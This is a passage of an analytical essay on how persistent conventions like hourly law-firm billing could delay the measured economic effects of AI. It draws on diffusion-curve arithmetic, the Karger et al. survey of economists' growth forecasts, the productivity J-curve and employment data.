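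The two thresholds measure different things. In Shin's model, a company can switch alone once it uses enough AI, but a law firm needs its client's consent, and the client's willingness depends on what other firms and clients do. Shin's model fits law firms' pay and targets better than their fees. A firm could charge every client a fixed price and keep judging its lawyers by their hours, especially if clients still want shadow bills. Hourly fees and timesheets therefore need separate forecasts, and timesheets could easily last longer.

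Shin predicts that by 2032, firms that judge staff by output will have productivity growth 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than firms that judge them by time. Over five years, that gap would put the output-based firms 8 to 10% ahead. Law firms would then have a visible reason to drop hourly targets, which are one of the things that keep them billing by the hour.

### What should change the forecast

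The survey itself will be the best indicator. The average share of alternative fees has moved by as much as 1.2 points in a single year with no lasting effect, so one good year means little. The figure for fiscal 2028, due in the summer of 2029, should be easier to interpret:

| Alternative share in fiscal 2028 | Implied switching rate | Median date from the renewal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| about 17% | 0.5% | 2079 |
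| about 21% | 3% | 2037 |
| about 32% | 10% | 2031 |

Some evidence will arrive sooner. DLA Piper's 40.9% was the highest share in the Am Law 100 for fiscal 2025. If Baker McKenzie or another firm on that list reports more than half within two years, and several of its closest competitors change their defaults, a switching rate of 5% would be more reasonable than 3%, and the median of the renewal estimate would move to 2033. If Baker McKenzie's own share barely rises, its clients are choosing hourly billing despite the new default, and the forecast should move later.

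Rates and hours show how much pressure firms are under. As long as both rise, partners have little reason to risk a new pricing method. If hours per lawyer fell and rates lagged inflation for two years, that would be a strong reason to move the forecast date earlier. A recession alone would be a weaker reason, because hourly billing survived the one in 2008, although clients could now use AI to do some of the work they stop buying.

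Clients' habits are as important to watch as firms' announcements. Thomson Reuters found that more than 80% of senior in-house lawyers don't require their outside firms to use AI. Satkunas expects pricing by value to appear in some parts of the market by about 2028. Large companies would remove one reason for keeping hours if they started to require fixed prices, and another if they stopped asking for shadow bills. A rise in flat fees with shadow bills would be much weaker evidence of a move away from hours.

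If the bar associations or the IRS decide that fixed fees must fall with every hour AI saves, firms will need timesheets to prove they have complied, and the switch away from hourly fees will slow down. A clear statement that lawyers may charge for the value of the result would speed it up.

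## What slow conventions mean for forecasts of growth and jobs

Lawyers could use AI all day in the 2030s but still bill by the hour, leaving the legal industry's recorded output almost unchanged. Many other industries could be in the same position, so anyone who forecasts AI's effect on a whole economy is also forecasting how long such conventions last, even without mentioning them.

### The same gain over ten years or forty

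Suppose AI could eventually raise a country's output by 20%, but each firm gets its share of the gain only after it reorganizes its work. Suppose also that reorganization follows an S-shaped logistic curve, and call the time it takes to go from 10% of firms to 90% the *spread*. The curve is steepest when half of firms have reorganized, and at that point

growth added in the peak year ≈ 1.1 × total gain ÷ spread

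Between 10% and 90%, the odds that a firm has reorganized rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. The 1.1 is a quarter of the natural logarithm of 81. A spread of 10 years adds about 2.2 percentage points to growth in the peak year, and a spread of 40 years adds about 0.55. (These are points of the output the country started with.)

| Years since 1% of firms had reorganized | Growth added, 10-year spread | 20-year spread | 40-year spread |
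|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 points | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The country eventually gains 20% in every column. After ten years, though, the gain would look like a boom in the first column and be indistinguishable from ordinary noise in the last.

A forecast of persistence time gives a rough value for the spread. If the replacement had 1% of users when the old convention lost its rationale, the old convention falls below half of users after about 1.05 times the spread. The 15-year median from past cases implies a spread of about 14 years and a peak of 1.5 points. Including QWERTY raises the median to 27 years, which implies a spread of about 26 years and a peak of 0.85 points.

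AI also keeps improving, so the possible gain would not stay at 20%. But an improvement helps only the firms that are ready for it:

growth added = gain × yearly change in the share of reorganized firms + that share × yearly change in the gain

If better models raised the possible gain from 20% to 25% in one year, that increase would add 0.15 percentage points to growth when 3% of firms have reorganized, and 2.5 points when half have.

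### What economists and others expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of the US economy collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, so the answers were probably more considered than in most polls, but only about 3% of the invited experts completed it.

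Each group's median forecast was that gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, would grow about 2.5% a year up to 2030. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0%. The economists' median for the late 2040s was also 2.5%.

Respondents also made forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave this a 14% chance on average. If it happened, they expected growth of 3.3% a year up to 2030 and 3.5% in the late 2040s. The AI company staff and policy researchers together expected 5.3% in the late 2040s. The economists' forecasts imply that rapid progress would make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger than in their main forecast.

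Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or trouble fitting it into existing work could delay its use. The 3.5% therefore already includes whatever delay each economist expected.

The economists' most common reason for expecting only modest growth was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to have a visible effect on productivity. One economist expected little effect on the workforce before 2030, because firms would need time to fit AI into production and policymakers would try to protect jobs.

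Another respondent pointed out that AI should add most to growth while industries are still adopting it. If industries finish around 2045, growth over the next five years would be much lower than if they were still partway through. In the table, too, a 10-year spread adds almost nothing to growth by year 20. A modest growth forecast for 2050 could therefore come from someone who expects conventions to change very slowly or from someone who expects them to have changed long before then.

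Conventions are only part of the delay the surveyed economists had in mind. Some cited shortages of energy and chips and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Others cited an aging population, trade wars and falling immigration.

### Where the disagreement comes from

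Karger and colleagues also split up the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for 16.1% of it, and disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress accounted for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. They conclude that economists disagree much more about AI's effects than about its pace, whereas Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast the technology will improve.

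The result depends on everyone having understood the scenarios the same way. Two economists who imagined rapid progress may have pictured quite different machines, and the calculation would count that as a disagreement about economic effects. It also combines slow and moderate progress into one category, so it counts disagreement over which of the two is likelier as disagreement about effects. This probably matters little, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart.

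Even so, the 16.1% covers the speed of reorganization as well as disagreement about how many new jobs will appear, how governments will respond and how large the eventual gain will be. Nobody has separated out the part that depends on conventions.

### The productivity J-curve

When a company builds a warehouse, statisticians count the building as investment, which is part of the country's output. When it spends the same money redesigning how it handles orders and retraining its staff, they record the cost but miss much of what it bought. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, modeled how this affects productivity statistics when a technology has uses across the whole economy. In their model, official statistics understate productivity growth at first, while firms are building up new ways of working, and overstate it later, when that work pays off.

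In a hypothetical firm, 100 workers make 100 units a year. For three years the firm takes 10 of them off production to design a new process, so output falls to 90 units a year. Then the 10 return, and all 100 workers make 120 units a year. The firm gave up 30 units of output to create the process. If wear and the return the firm could have earned elsewhere come to 9 units a year, the firm is using 109 units of input to make 120.

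| | Before | During the redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that statisticians count | 100 | 90 | 120 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Productivity if they also counted the process | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

When statistics leave out intangible investment, a firm's measured productivity can drop by 10% and then jump by a third, while its true productivity rises by 10% without ever falling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for intangible investment related to computer hardware and software, total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital together) in the United States was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed.

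A fast reorganization can therefore look worse at first than a slow one. If every firm had the same costs and gains as the one in the table, and firms began their redesigns along the curve with the 10-year spread, recorded output would not rise above its starting level until about 27% of firms had begun, roughly eight years after the first 1%. With a 40-year spread, so few firms would be redesigning at once that recorded output would never dip, and after eight years it would be slightly higher than with the 10-year spread.

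The J-curve can be used to excuse any disappointing productivity figure, because productivity could be flat whether firms were investing heavily in new ways of working or doing nothing. It is a useful explanation only when there is separate evidence of the investment, such as staff moved to redesign work or rising spending on retraining and data. The correction may also be small. One economist in the Karger survey applied the J-curve by assuming that total factor productivity would grow 0.4 times as fast as labor productivity until 2030 and 0.5 times as fast by 2050, compared with 0.45 in the past. If labor productivity grew by 3% a year, annual growth in total factor productivity would be 0.15 percentage points lower than at the past ratio until 2030 and 0.15 points higher by 2050.

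American labor productivity rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, close to the 1.9% a year that Karger and colleagues give as the recent average. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the annualized rate for the latest quarter alone, which implies an annualized rate of only about 1.6% over the previous three quarters. Manufacturing productivity rose by only 0.3%. One strong quarter is weak evidence, and Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) notes that productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, so the growth began before generative AI was in wide use.

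### Output counted in hours or users

An old convention can also hide change when people count output in its units. Suppose a law firm handles 100 similar matters a year at 10 hours each, charges $600 an hour and earns $600,000. With AI, each matter takes 5 hours. The firm now handles 140 matters, raises its rate to $660 and earns $462,000.

Statisticians measure real output by dividing revenue by a price index. If the index follows hourly rates, prices rose by 10% and the firm's output fell by 30%, the same as its hours. If it follows the price per matter, which fell from $6,000 to $3,300, output rose by 40%. Output per hour is unchanged on the first measure and doubles on the second. When an industry's output is measured in hours, its measured output per hour cannot rise, even if better tools let it do more work in each hour.

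Counting users creates a similar problem for software. The customer service department in the earlier example went from 100 seats to 60, so it would look like a shrinking customer even if the software now answers more questions than before.

An economist in the Karger survey argued that GDP misses many uses of ChatGPT because they involve no payment. The economist added that AI could make a service such as medical diagnosis cheaper, which would lower the value added that GDP records for it. Forecasts of GDP can therefore differ from forecasts of how much better off people will be, and slow change in pricing conventions is one possible reason. For an industry that still bills by the hour, counts of finished work, such as matters closed or claims settled, are a better guide than revenue.

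### Jobs

A convention's lag also affects whether an occupation shrinks through layoffs or attrition. Suppose AI will eventually let an occupation do its work with 40% fewer people, and that 3% of the original workforce leaves each year through retirement or a change of career. With a 10-year spread, employers would cut about 4.4% of the original jobs in the peak year, which is more than the number of people leaving, so there would be layoffs. With a 40-year spread, the peak is 1.1%, and employers could make the cuts just by hiring fewer replacements.

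The economists in the Karger survey expected more people to leave the workforce than to become unemployed. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast for unemployment in 2050 was 6%, but they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55%. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI. They took the gap between that 55% and the 59.2% that economists expected if progress was slow, and multiplied it by about 270 million adults. The slow scenario still includes a good deal of AI, so the figure is the difference between two scenarios with AI.

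Some jobs may disappear before firms change any of their conventions. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, cited by Karger and colleagues, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. A firm can stop hiring juniors without changing how it bills or organizes its work. But the cause of the decline is disputed, because Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark but found no link to whether employers had adopted AI.

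### Forecasts of AI that were too low

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

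The same people may also be underestimating how fast institutions will change. Revenue is stronger evidence of this than test scores, because customers are paying. But a company can spend heavily on AI without changing any of its conventions, as most law firms have done so far. And even if American customers paid all of the $100 billion, it would be only about 0.3% of US GDP.

The closest Todd came to measuring a change in working life was the share of work tasks done with AI's help. It reached 5.7% at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. These forecasts were also too low, but they were about how much people use AI. None of the forecasts Todd scored was about how long an old way of pricing or organizing would last.

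Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet. Two years after 1% of firms have reorganized, growth would be only 0.2 percentage points higher if reorganization takes 10 years to spread, and 0.03 points higher if it takes 40. Neither effect would be visible in national statistics, so the forecasters' accuracy over the last 18 months isn't evidence that change will be slow.

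Todd's results suggest that the economists' 14% chance of rapid progress was too low, but raising it hardly changes their growth forecast. Their median forecasts for the three scenarios (2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% a year up to 2030) average 2.5% when weighted by the chances they gave each scenario. If the chance of rapid progress were 50%, and the chances of the other two scenarios shrank in proportion, the average would be 2.8%. Karger and colleagues compare their results with a second survey, from February 2026, of a different group of economists. That group's median chance of rapid progress was 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, but its median growth forecast was still 2.5%.

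The forecast for the rapid scenario could be far too low, which would matter much more. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have anchored on past growth, because the survey displayed it prominently. The economists were uncertain, and their median range for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance of growth below that range and a 10% chance above it.

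### Common errors in economic forecasts

Forecasters often use one lag for the whole economy. Suppose half of the economy reorganizes with a 10-year spread and the other half with a 40-year spread. A forecaster who used the average, 25 years, would predict that added growth peaks at about 0.9 points in year 26. It would actually peak at 1.1 points around year 10, and by year 26 the two halves together would add less than 0.2. The mix of industries also changes. The economists in the Karger survey expected care and service jobs to rise from about 46% of the labor force in 2025 to 57% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, so the lags in those industries would matter increasingly.

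Forecasters can also go wrong by treating the use of AI as reorganization. About a quarter of American firms use AI, so crediting each with the full 20% gain from reorganizing would imply that output is already 5% higher than it would otherwise be. It is also wrong to count no gain until a firm reorganizes. If AI helps with 5.7% of tasks and speeds each up by 15 to 30%, as field studies suggest, output would be roughly 1 to 2% higher with no change in any convention.

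Change may also be uneven. A forecaster who projected the peak year's 2.2 points of added growth over 20 years would expect output to rise by about 55%, but the whole gain is 20%. The S-curve is an average across industries. If an industry that makes up 5% of the economy abandoned its old convention all at once, it would add one percentage point to growth that year and nothing in the years around it. Conventions that people follow because they expect others to can end this way, as the Nasdaq dealers' convention did.

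Averaging over scenarios also makes the forecast misleadingly smooth. If spread times of 10, 20 and 40 years are equally likely, the average added growth in year 10 is about 0.9 percentage points, but the three cases give 2.2, 0.3 and 0.06. The three separate figures would be more useful to a government planning its budget or its unemployment insurance.
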